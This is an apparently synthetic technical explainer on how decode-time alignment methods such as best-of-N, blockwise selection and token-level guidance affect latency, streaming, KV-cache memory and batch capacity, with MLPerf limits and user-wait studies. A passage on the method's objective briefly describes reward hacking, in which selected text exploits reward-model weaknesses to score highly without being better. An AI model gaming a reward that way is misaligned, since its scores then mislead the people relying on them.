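# Latency, streaming and serving limits on decode-time alignment

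## How a served model writes an answer, and where decode-time alignment steps in

Decode-time alignment changes how a language model generates its output, or which of several outputs the user receives, to better fit a stated preference or rule. It leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, unchanged. Research papers often call it inference-time alignment. The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on examples of what people prefer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that fine-tuning is expensive and that a developer may have to repeat it for each new application, group of users or change in safety requirements. Decode-time methods avoid this training but add computation to every answer.

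In an overnight job, that extra work mainly costs money, but in a chat product it also makes users wait. They watch the words appear as the model produces them, and they share the hardware with many other users. How much delay a method adds depends on how the server turns a prompt into text.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Andes*, a study of text streaming services, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) count an average of 1.3 tokens per word. On each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server draws one and adds it to the text. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, divide this process into two phases. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer.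 Decode produces the rest one token per pass, because each new token depends on the one before it.

Every pass also needs information about all the earlier tokens. Each attention layer, which relates a token to the text before it, computes two vectors per token, a key and a value. The server stores these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, by 128 KiB for Llama-3.1-8B, and takes up memory for as long as the sequence is active.

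Prefill and decode strain different parts of the GPU. A GPU does arithmetic and fetches data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long an operation takes. Prefill fetches each weight once and applies it to the whole prompt, perhaps a thousand tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user fetches every weight in the model to process one token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts single-user decode at roughly one to two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, a small fraction of what the chip could do.

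A short calculation shows where the balance tips. Take a model with P parameters stored at 2 bytes each, on a GPU with memory bandwidth W and peak arithmetic rate C. One decode step over a batch of B sequences then needs

fetch time = 2P / W

arithmetic time = 2P × B / C

since each token requires about two operations per parameter. The fetch time does not depend on B, because one fetch serves the whole batch. The two times are equal when B = C / W. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, give the peak rates of an NVIDIA B200 as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations and 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, which puts the crossover at about 281 sequences. With the efficiencies they assume for real systems (40% of peak arithmetic, 70% of peak bandwidth) it falls to about 160. A similar calculation in the blog post *How fast can an LLM go?*, for the older H100 with weights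 stored at one byte each, gives 295.

For Gemma-4-31B, which has 31 billion parameters, fetching the weights on a B200 takes at least 7.75 ms, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.03 ms. When the server has only one user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of each step. This idle capacity is the reason for most of the optimism about decode-time alignment. If the server drafts four candidate answers for that user instead of one, all four share the same fetch, and the step takes hardly any longer.

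### Many users in one batch

Operators of busy servers already fill the idle capacity with other users' requests. With continuous batching, the server rebuilds the batch at every step, so a waiting request can take the place of a finished one while the rest of the batch is still running.

If the server runs a long prompt's prefill as one uninterrupted step, all other answers pause until it ends. The usual remedy is chunked prefill, which gives each step a fixed budget of tokens. The server first generates one token for each running answer, then uses the rest of the budget to process a piece of the new prompt. Running answers continue slightly more slowly, and the new request's first token arrives somewhat later than it would after an uninterrupted prefill. Under load, however, the fuller steps let the server sustain more requests and shorten the queue. According to its user guide, vLLM, a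 widely used open-source serving engine, turns on chunked prefill by default wherever possible.

During decode, memory bandwidth limits the multiplications with the weights at small batch sizes, and computation limits them at large ones. Ho and colleagues explain that attention stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. Each sequence has its own KV cache, which the hardware must read in full at every step, and no other sequence can use that read.

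Measurements support this for some models. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) profiled four models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on an H100 and found that memory limited decode even at the largest batches that fit, with the attention code stalled on data for more than half its cycles. For OPT-2.7B, running time stayed nearly flat up to 32 requests. Going from one request to 256 raised throughput from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a 34-fold increase, compared with the 256-fold increase that perfect sharing would have given. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, instead found in simulations that decode shifted towards the compute limit as batches grew, so much that its decode chip performed worse than an H100 at a batch size of 256.

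Model design may account for much of the difference. For a sequence of 1,200 tokens, the constants in Ho and colleagues' paper imply that each step requires about 0.17 ms of cache reading and 0.07 ms of arithmetic on Gemma-4-31B. On Qwen-3.6-27B, a model of similar size, the figures are 0.03 ms and 0.06 ms. A large batch would therefore reach the memory limit on Gemma and the compute limit on Qwen. On either model, beyond some batch size, each additional sequence makes the step longer for everyone in the batch, and each additional candidate answer counts as a sequence.

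### Streaming and the two measures of waiting

In a streaming product, the server sends each token to the user as soon as the model generates it. Liu and colleagues divide the user's experience into an initial wait and a period of reading, and serving engineers have a metric for each.

Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending the request to receiving the first token of the output. It covers prefill and also any time the request spends in a queue. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time between tokens after the first. *InferenceBench* (2026) computes it as the time from the first token to the last, divided by the number of tokens minus one. Rearranging that definition gives the total time for an answer of L tokens:

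total time = TTFT + (L − 1) × TPOT

The running example is a chat product. Its prompt has 1,000 tokens, including the instructions and the earlier conversation, and its answer has 400 tokens, or about 300 words. TTFT is 0.5 s and TPOT is 20 ms. Without an alignment method, the answer starts at 0.5 s and ends at about 8.5 s (0.5 + 399 × 0.02 = 8.48 s).

These figures are demanding but realistic. For a model of about 70 billion parameters serving 64 simultaneous users on two H100s, *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates a theoretical minimum of 37 ms for the prefill of a 1,024-token prompt and 12.75 ms for each decode step. It finds that most real systems reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical performance. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf benchmarks, sets its interactive limits for the GPT-OSS 120B model at a TTFT of 2 s and a TPOT of 15 ms, so the example product has a stricter TTFT limit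 and a slightly looser TPOT limit.

TTFT and average TPOT can both miss delays that users notice, including those that decode-time alignment causes. Liu and colleagues describe a request that the server suspends halfway through. The user runs out of text to read and waits, but the first and last tokens arrive on time, so neither measure registers the pause. TTFT also reflects the user's wait only if the server shows the first token as soon as it generates it. A method that generates several answers and then chooses among them produces its first token at 0.5 s, like any other method, but the user sees nothing until it has chosen. For such methods, the relevant measure is the time to first visible text.

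Streaming also means that the server can't replace a sentence already on the screen without visibly rewriting what the user has read. Decode-time alignment methods improve an answer by keeping several alternatives open and choosing between them late, so each method has to either limit its choices or respond more slowly.

### What the methods aim at

Nearly all these methods choose using a reward model, a second model that gives a prompt x and a response y a score r(x, y) meant to predict human preference. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and a response that scores one point higher is preferred 73% of the time.

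The score is a prediction, and pushing it as high as possible is unwise. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the danger, known as reward hacking: the selected text exploits weaknesses in the reward model and earns a high score without being any better. The usual safeguard is to seek reward while charging for distance from the original model, which presumably writes fluent and sensible text. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives to a response. The task is then to find the distribution q over responses that maximises

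average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of p* gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q equals p*, so p* is the solution. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) credit Korbak and colleagues with bringing this observation to language models in 2022 and trace the mathematics to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

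Suppose, for example, that the base model gives answer A with probability 90% and answer B with 10%, and B scores two points higher. The tilted distribution gives B a probability of 12% with β = 10, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring answer always wins, however unlikely it was under the base model. As β grows, the reward stops having any effect. Papers define β differently, so it helps to check each definition. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so a larger value means a stronger tilt. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward by β, as here, but calls β an inverse temperature, a name that usually belongs to the multiplier.

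No server can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate even at a length of 400 tokens. Practical methods approximate the distribution, and they differ in how much text they generate before scoring it with the reward.

### Three families of method

**Ranking complete answers.** In best-of-N, the server draws N complete responses from the base model, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. There is no β to set. Instead, N controls how far the result moves towards high reward and away from the base model, with a larger N moving it further. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-N reaches the tilted distribution in the limit under simplifying assumptions, and a later analysis in which it need not do so for finite N. Soft best-of-N picks among the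 candidates at random, with probabilities that favour high scores, and its gap from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Some methods choose among blocks, which are runs of consecutive tokens, such as sentences, that the server generates and scores as units. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which the server draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats from there until the answer ends. Tree search also generates and scores blocks, but it keeps several partial answers at once. In the form that Quamar and colleagues describe, the server extends each partial answer with several new blocks, scores all the results, and keeps a fixed number for the next round.

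**Adjusting each token.** Token-level guidance generates a single answer and adjusts the token probabilities at every step. Before the server draws the next token, a scorer rates the possible continuations, and the server multiplies each token's base probability by the exponential of its weighted score. This shifts probability from tokens that tend to lead to poor answers to more promising ones.

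Unlike the first family, the second and third must score unfinished text. A reward model trained on complete answers may not give a meaningful score to the first six words of one. Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer, which predicts the average reward the base model would earn if it continued from that point. Quamar and colleagues use process reward models, which are trained to rate partial work.

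The approximation is greater at the token level. To follow the tilted distribution exactly, the server would have to weight each candidate token by the average of exp(r / β) over every way the answer could continue. Chittepu and colleagues note that nobody can compute this average and that token-level methods do not match it. Mudgal and colleagues prove their token-by-token rule optimal, but for an objective defined one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the one over whole answers. Their rule uses the average reward, whereas the exact rule uses the average of the reward's exponential, and the two differ whenever the possible continuations vary a lot in quality.

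Best-of-N has the clearest link to the target of the decode-time methods but is the worst fit for streaming, which matters for products. In Chittepu and colleagues' own experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, it did best among the decode-time methods and came close to fine-tuned models. Blockwise selection partly eases the problem. Mudgal and colleagues found that it reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

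### Who waits, and for what

Each family adds its delay at a different point. The times below are for the running example and hold only if the extra work does not slow the server's decode steps.

| Family | First visible text | Every later token | Other users on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking complete answers | Waits for all N answers to finish and for their scores: 8.5 s or more, against 0.5 s | No further wait, since the whole text is ready | One user takes N places in the batch for the whole answer |
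| Choosing among blocks | Waits for the first block and its scores: about 0.9 s plus scoring for a 20-token block | Arrives in bursts, with a wait for each new block | One user takes K places in the batch, and more in a tree search |
| Adjusting each token | Waits for one scorer call | Waits for a scorer call every time | One user takes one place, but the scorer uses GPU time and may hold up the shared step |

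With token-level guidance, small delays add up. If the scorer adds 5 ms to each token, the first word arrives at 0.505 s, a delay too small to notice, but TPOT rises from 20 to 25 ms and the answer ends two seconds later, at about 10.5 s. The same scorer slows a small, fast model by a larger proportion. The developers of vLLM report that a step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can take as little as 5 ms of GPU time on an H100, so a 5 ms scorer call would roughly double the step time.

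The last column is the hardest to quantify because it depends on how busy the server is. When the server is quiet, the additional candidates use compute that would otherwise sit idle. Near full load, they make other users' requests wait, and a small difference in throughput can cause a large difference in waiting time. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two serving engines with matched prefill settings and found that one sustained only 4.6% less throughput than the other near its limit, yet their median TTFTs differed by a factor of 12.3. The slower engine couldn't quite keep up with incoming requests, so its queue grew throughout the test. A decode-time method that uses a few percent of a busy server's capacity could cause similar delays for users who didn't request it.

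Serving software does not make decode-time alignment especially easy. The current version of vLLM no longer has a built-in option for drawing several answers and returning the best, which the project removed, citing limited use. It also no longer lets an individual request supply its own code for adjusting token probabilities. An operator can still install such code, but only at startup and for the whole server. A team that wants to rerank answers has to send the N requests, collect the answers and score them in its own software.

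## How long users can be made to wait

To decide whether the delay from an alignment method is acceptable, a team needs one limit on the time to the first visible text and another on the pace of the text after it. A limit on total time is not enough, because an answer that starts at 0.5 s and streams for 8 s takes as long as one that appears all at once at 8.5 s, but lets the user start reading 8 s earlier.

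### The limits in industry benchmarks

The MLPerf Inference benchmarks set both kinds of limit for several models. A system must meet them at the 99th percentile, so at most one measurement in a hundred may be slower. The table gives the limits for a strict "interactive" scenario and a looser "server" one. The limits for GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, come from MLCommons' description of version 6.0. The others come from NVIDIA's list of its results in version 6.1, which Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) dates to 16 September 2026.

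| Model and scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 67 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms | 67 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, interactive | 0.5 s | 30 ms | 33 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.0 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3.0 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, server | 2.0 s | 100 ms | 10 tokens/s |
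| Llama 2 70B, server | 2.0 s | 200 ms | 5 tokens/s |

The limits for DeepSeek-R1 are the same in both rounds. For interactive GPT-OSS, NVIDIA lists 20 ms per token, while MLCommons listed 15 ms, so either version 6.1 loosened the limit or one of the two pages is wrong.

Strict latency limits reduce how many tokens a system can produce. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-R1 results for one system of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs under three sets of rules. The system produced 1.18 million tokens per second with no latency limit, less than 1% below that under the server limits, and 0.65 million, or about 45% less, under the interactive limits. An operator who promises users 15 ms per token when 80 ms would be enough may therefore need almost twice the hardware, and has less capacity left for generating extra candidates or running a reward model.

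MLCommons has also begun to publish results without a single cut-off. Its newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, runs each system at several levels of load and plots total throughput against tokens per second for each user (MLCommons, 2026). A buyer can then choose a point on the curve, but still needs some knowledge of what users notice.

### Reading speed

In their work on streaming quality, Liu and colleagues put reading speed at about 4 to 5 tokens per second, or 200 to 250 ms per token. At their ratio of 1.3 tokens per word, that is roughly 185 to 230 words per minute. The server limit for Llama 2 70B matches this pace, and the interactive limit for DeepSeek-R1 is more than 13 times faster.

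The running example writes 50 tokens per second. Someone who reads 5 tokens per second needs 80 s for the 400-token answer, which the server finishes in about 8 s. Unread text piles up quickly. If the server writes g tokens per second and the user reads r, then t seconds after the first word the user has

unread text = (g − r) × t tokens, enough for (g − r) × t / r seconds of reading

If the server generates g = 50 tokens per second and the user reads r = 5, one second of streaming leaves 45 unread tokens, which take 9 s to read. The stream could then pause for several seconds without the user running out of text. A decode-time method can use that time to score or replace text the server has not yet shown, but it has no such time before the first word, when the user has nothing to read.

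Some users skim or jump to the conclusion, so a sensible target speed is well above reading speed. But very fast text may not please users more. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that showed people the same texts at different speeds. Participants rated quality highest at a pace slightly faster than average reading, though the effect was small. The paper also cites a study by Jin and Gong, in which people accepted answers more readily when the text came word by word than when it came line by line. The difference shrank when they needed to understand the content. Methods that release text in blocks may therefore make users somewhat less willing to accept answers.

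Reading speed doesn't matter when nobody reads the output as it arrives. A programmer who asks for a function usually wants to run it, and can't until the last line is written. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly during a task, must usually wait for one call to finish before acting on its output. NVIDIA describes agents that chain dozens to hundreds of calls. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in sequence, each like the running example. At 20 ms per token the calls take about 14 minutes, while at a reading pace of 200 ms they would take more than two hours. A scorer that adds 5 ms per token, which a reader would never notice, adds over three minutes in total. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, MLCommons' announcement of the version 6.0 results, links the tight DeepSeek-R1 limits to agents and other language-model applications.

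### A longer wait for the first word

Designers have long relied on rules of thumb from research on older computer systems to judge how long users can wait for an answer to begin. A response within about 0.1 s feels immediate, one within 1 s preserves the user's train of thought, and after about 10 s attention drifts. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer waits have the same harmful effects on chatbot users.

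The participants were 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least monthly. Each was randomly assigned a time to first token of 2, 9 or 20 s. Half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as improving a draft email. Everyone used GPT-4o through a chat page that showed a pulsing cursor until the assigned time, then streamed the answer at 25 tokens per second. After three tasks, the participants rated the assistant on seven scales, each from 1 to 7.

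Longer waits raised two of the ratings and lowered none. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2 s group, 6.09 in the 9 s group and 6.11 in the 20 s group. Usefulness averaged 6.19 in the 2 s group and 6.44 in the 9 s group. According to the abstract, the 2 s answers were rated less useful than those at both longer waits, but the detailed results show a significant difference only between the 2 s and 9 s groups. Latency had no significant effect on the other five scales, which included clarity and trust, or on the number of prompts people sent.

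In the creative tasks, 29% of participants reported noticing a delay at 2 s, 61% at 9 s and 80% at 20 s, and the figures for advice tasks were similar. Of the 140 people who noticed, about 45% wrote that the delay made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7% described frustration or disruption, although such comments became more common with longer waits.

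These results are encouraging for slow methods, but I would not build a product on them alone. The rating differences are about a third of a point or less. The researchers also dropped 63 people whose typical delay exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%, a rule that allowed up to 0.4 s of extra delay in the 2 s group and 4 s in the 20 s group. Most importantly, the participants were paid to finish the tasks, while a customer facing the same 20 s wait can close the page.

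### Text that appears at once, and text that arrives slowly

Chen and colleagues studied people who were free to leave, mainly using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and may vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site stored earlier answers to save money. When a visitor's opening question matched a stored one, the site randomly either streamed a fresh answer or replayed an old one from the same model. The median replay appeared in full in 0.3 s, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 s to complete.

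Voters preferred slower, streamed answers to replays that appeared all at once. Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes (those that picked a winner) between a replay and a fresh, streamed answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate that a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Differences in wording can't explain this, because the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of them when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed answers superficial or incorrect.

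The penalty may differ in size in an ordinary chat product. Ten prompts, many of them short factual questions, made up 62% of the answers eligible for the draw. The side-by-side layout also had an effect, since a replay lost more approval next to an answer that was still being written than next to another replay. But it lost some approval in both cases, and the voting penalty was larger for long answers, at 48 points for those averaging over 1,500 characters.

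In the second study, Chen and colleagues tested whether taking longer helps or hurts a streamed answer. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so the researchers used delays caused by congestion at the model providers, which slowed some answers but not others of the same length from the same model. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage in the vote, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the time. But each doubling of the time for the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 points, from a base of 22%. Most of that drop came from the slowest fifth of waits.

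A third study found an effect in the same direction in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. Across 4.4 million replies, users were less likely to continue the conversation after congestion had slowed a reply. This held when the comparison covered only models in use during the same hour.

In both papers, people did not judge faster answers to be better. The papers disagree about whether a longer wait makes people rate an answer higher, probably in part because they measured different waits. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the streaming speed fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the time to the complete answer. The papers also differ on how waiting affects behaviour, and there the larger study deserves more weight. The smaller one had 240 participants, too few to detect a change of one or two percentage points, and they were paid, so they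 had to continue regardless of the wait.

Neither paper isolates the effect of showing the first word at 0.5 s rather than 2 s, so the case for staying under a second still rests on the older research. That research includes a finding, cited by Tan and colleagues, that web search users notice delays above roughly 1 s. The experiments also don't test the combination that best-of-N produces, a long wait followed by text that can appear all at once.

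### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and many products hide them. The first token then arrives long before the first visible text. If the model writes R hidden tokens, the user waits for

time to first visible text = TTFT + R × TPOT

With 1,000 hidden tokens, the first word in the running example appears after 20.5 s instead of 0.5 s. A system that only just met MLPerf's interactive limits for DeepSeek-R1 would take 16.5 s, and one that only just met the server limits would take 82 s. Most of the wait now depends on the time per token, which hardly mattered when the reader could see the tokens as they were generated.

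Tan and colleagues chose their 20 s condition partly because they considered it realistic for reasoning models, and recent measurements show waits of similar length. NVIDIA (2026) reports MLPerf Endpoints results for Kimi K3, tested on agent tasks that mix reasoning, tool calls and responses. One system reached a 90th-percentile TTFT of 2.3 s and an average of 56 tokens per second per user. A newer system, handling far more simultaneous requests, reached 4.7 s and 50 tokens per second. At those speeds, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 18 to 20 s. On compar:IA, which offers reasoning models alongside others, a quarter of the fresh answers in the replay study took more than 20.3 s to complete.

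Hidden reasoning changes how much an alignment method adds to the wait for the first visible word. Waiting 0.4 s for a block of the visible answer nearly doubles a 0.5 s wait, but adds only 2% if the user has already waited 20 s for the model to reason. A 5 ms scorer call on every token, however, adds 5 s if the model generates 1,000 hidden tokens first. A team can avoid that delay by steering only the visible answer, if its rules concern what the user reads and not how the model reasons.

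Waiting is easier for users when the screen shows the system working. compar:IA shows the reasoning text in a panel above the answer, and Tan and colleagues cite a study in which a simple message that the system was analysing the request increased trust. In experiments by Buell and Norton, which Chen and colleagues describe, people valued a travel website more when it displayed its search in progress, at every wait from 10 to 60 s, but their valuation still tended to fall as the wait grew.

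### Four budgets

The four budgets below are judgements based on this evidence, and a team with data on its own users should adjust them. They assume the running example's unaided speed, a TTFT of 0.5 s and a TPOT of 20 ms.

| Product | First visible text | Pace afterwards | Room for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (the running example) | 1 s typically, 2 s at the 99th percentile | 40 ms per token on average | 0.5 s before the first word, then 20 ms per token |
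| Voice assistant | First sound within 1 s | About 300 ms per token, without gaps | Almost none before the first phrase, then nearly 3 s per phrase |
| Reasoning mode | Sign of progress within 1 s, answer within 20 s | 20 ms per hidden token, 40 ms per visible token | Shared with the reasoning itself |
| Offline job | No limit | No limit per token, only a deadline for the job | Whatever throughput the deadline leaves |

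At 40 ms per token, the chat product would stream as fast as Tan and colleagues streamed their answers, which is still five to six times faster than people read. Choosing among 20-token blocks just fits the budget, with about 0.1 s left for scoring the first block. However, using the whole budget would make the answer end at about 17 s instead of 8.5 s. If the compar:IA estimate applied to this product, that doubling would lower the rate of follow-up questions by 1.3 percentage points.

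A voice assistant has less time than a text interface before its output must start, but more time afterwards. Suppose that recognising the user's speech and producing the first sound take 0.3 s together, and that speech synthesis needs a ten-token phrase before it can begin. The model takes 0.68 s to generate that phrase, so the user waits 0.98 s in total. At 150 words per minute, the phrase takes about 3 s to speak. In that time the server can generate about 150 more tokens, so it could draft and compare several versions of the next sentence. A pause partway through is harder to hide in speech than on a screen, because a listener has no unread text to read in the meantime.

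In the reasoning mode, the 20 s limit allows 975 hidden tokens at 20 ms each. Steering each token with a scorer that takes 5 ms would reduce that to 780, so the scorer would help overall only if it improved the answer more than the lost fifth of the reasoning would have. Problems that need several minutes of reasoning fit better in a mode that lets users leave and notifies them when the answer is ready.

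No user waits for each answer in an offline job, so the team can calculate the required speed from the deadline. Writing 10,000 answers of 400 tokens in eight hours requires an average of 139 tokens per second across the whole server. Best-of-16 raises that to about 2,200, and the team must also allow time to score 160,000 candidates.

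## What extra candidates cost in memory and batch capacity

Best-of-16 turns one request into 16 sequences, and each takes up space in the KV cache while the server generates it. With a large model, the server can run out of cache space before it runs out of computing power. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) reports that cache capacity, not computing power, limited the number of active requests for Llama 3.1 405B on H100 GPUs.

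### Cache size per token

An attention layer runs several calculations, known as heads, side by side. In most newer models, a group of heads shares one set of keys and values, which makes up a KV head. For each token, every KV head in every layer stores one key and one value, so

KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

where the head dimension is the length of each stored vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per value, it needs

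2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB per token

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much key-value cache memory it needs per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists 0.82 MB per token for Llama-2-13B, in which every head keeps its own keys and values, but only 0.33 MB for Llama-3-70B, in which eight heads share each set.

Suppose the running example uses Llama-3.1-8B on one 80 GB H100. The weights take about 16 GB, and reserving 10 GB for working memory leaves 50 GiB for the cache, enough for 409,600 tokens. Each user eventually needs 1,400 tokens, 1,000 for the prompt and 400 for the answer, so 292 users fit. With a cache as large per token as Llama-2-13B's, the same 50 GiB would hold 46 users.

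### Sharing the prompt among candidates

All candidates for a request start from the same prompt, so the server can store the prompt's keys and values once. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, which divides the key-value cache into small pages and counts how many sequences use each one. Every candidate points to the same prompt pages. Before a candidate writes to a page that others still use, usually the partly filled last page of the prompt, the server copies the page for it. The candidate then fills its own pages.

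With a prompt of P tokens and answers of L tokens, N candidates occupy P + N × L tokens. Best-of-16 in the running example needs 1,000 + 16 × 400 = 7,400 tokens per user, so 55 users fit. Without sharing, it would need 22,400 tokens, and only 18 would fit. Compared with a single answer, best-of-N multiplies the memory per user by

(P + N × L) / (P + L) = 1 + (N − 1) × L / (P + L)

Each extra candidate adds only the answer, 400 of the 1,400 tokens, which is why the factor is 5.3 and not 16. It changes a great deal with the length of the prompt:

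| Prompt length, with a 400-token answer | Users with one answer | Users with best-of-16, prompt shared | Memory factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 819 | 63 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 292 | 55 | 5.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 48 | 28 | 1.7 |

Singh's description of parallel sampling with page sharing as "nearly free in memory" is fair for a few short answers to a long prompt. In *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommendation model whose input makes up most of each sequence, sharing limited peak GPU memory to about 17% above the baseline. But Kwon and colleagues saved only 6.1 to 9.8% of cache memory on the short instructions of the Alpaca dataset, and 16.2 to 30.5% on ShareGPT conversations. In the running example, sharing saves 67%, but best-of-16 still needs more than five times the memory of a single answer.

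The saving also depends on the software and the model. A team that sends its candidates as separate requests needs prefix caching, which lets requests with the same opening text reuse its stored keys and values. Without it, the example server can again serve only 18 users. Some newer models replace part of their attention with linear attention, which condenses all earlier text into a state of fixed size. Each candidate must update its own state, so N candidates need N copies in those layers, regardless of prompt length. *KVBuffer* (2026) tests one such model, Qwen3-Next, and notes that the memory pool for these states limits how many requests can run at once.

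These counts are for answers at their full length. If users arrive at different times, the average answer is only half written, and the server could hold about 341 users with one answer each or 97 with best-of-16. An operator who admits that many needs a plan for when the cache fills up. In Kwon and colleagues' design, vLLM suspends the newest requests first. It removes all of a request's candidates from the GPU together and later restores or recomputes their caches.

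### Why a larger N takes longer

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why drawing more candidates can lengthen the wait. One applies even on an idle server, because the set isn't finished until its longest answer is. If answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest answer averages 456 tokens for N = 2, 503 for N = 4 and 577 for N = 16. At 20 ms per token, best-of-16 takes about 12 s before any scoring, compared with 8.5 s for a single answer.

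On a full server, some candidates must also wait for others to finish. If the free cache holds only eight of a user's 16 candidates, the server needs two rounds, and 400-token answers take about 16.5 s. *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (2025) describes a scheduler for devices with little memory. It splits the candidates into groups that fit and orders them to reuse as much cached text as possible from one group to the next. Working in rounds is inefficient because the hardware fetches the weights again each time. In *Decode Token Parallelism*, four passes of 32 sequences through the non-attention part of a layer took 3.17 times as long as one pass of 128.

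The remaining cause also slows other users' requests, because each extra sequence lengthens the decode step that the whole batch shares. Jacobson and colleagues consider this slowdown negligible when N is small compared with the number of sequences the server is already decoding. That holds for one request, but not if the product generates N candidates for every user.

Sharing the prompt's cache does little to shorten the step. As Singh points out, it saves capacity, not bandwidth. Each candidate's attention still reads the prompt's keys and values at every step, unless the operator uses attention code that reads the shared part once for the whole set. With Singh's peak figures for the H100 (989.5 × 10¹² operations and 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second), a rough estimate is

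step time = the longer of weight fetch and arithmetic + cache reading

For 292 users with one full-length answer each, this gives 4.8 + 16.0 = 20.8 ms, close to the example's TPOT. For 55 users with best-of-16, or 880 sequences, it gives 14.3 + 48.2 = 62.5 ms. The server holds about a fifth as many users, and each decoding step takes three times as long. Its decoding rate falls from 35 completed requests per second to 2.2, a factor of 16. Including prefill, which the server does once per user in both cases, narrows the overall gap to roughly tenfold.

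Long contexts make the slowdown worse. *HiKV* (2026) estimates that in long-context use of Llama-3-8B, the cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic with one sequence and over 90% with 64. *AlignedServe* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s with 64 sequences in the batch. When all 64 had 32-token prompts, a step took 13.49 ms once each answer had reached 600 tokens. Replacing one of the prompts with a 4,096-token prompt raised this to 18.29 ms, and replacing four raised it to 21.73 ms, an increase of 61% for every sequence in the batch. One user requesting four candidates about a long document adds a similar load. The effect would probably be smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, which stores a quarter as much cache per token.

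### The reward model's memory and time

The reward model also takes up memory. Jacobson and colleagues used reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the models that generated the answers. At 16 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter reward model occupy about 15 GiB. If it shares the GPU in the example, 35 GiB remains for the cache, and capacity drops from 292 users to 204 with one answer each, or from 55 to 38 with best-of-16.

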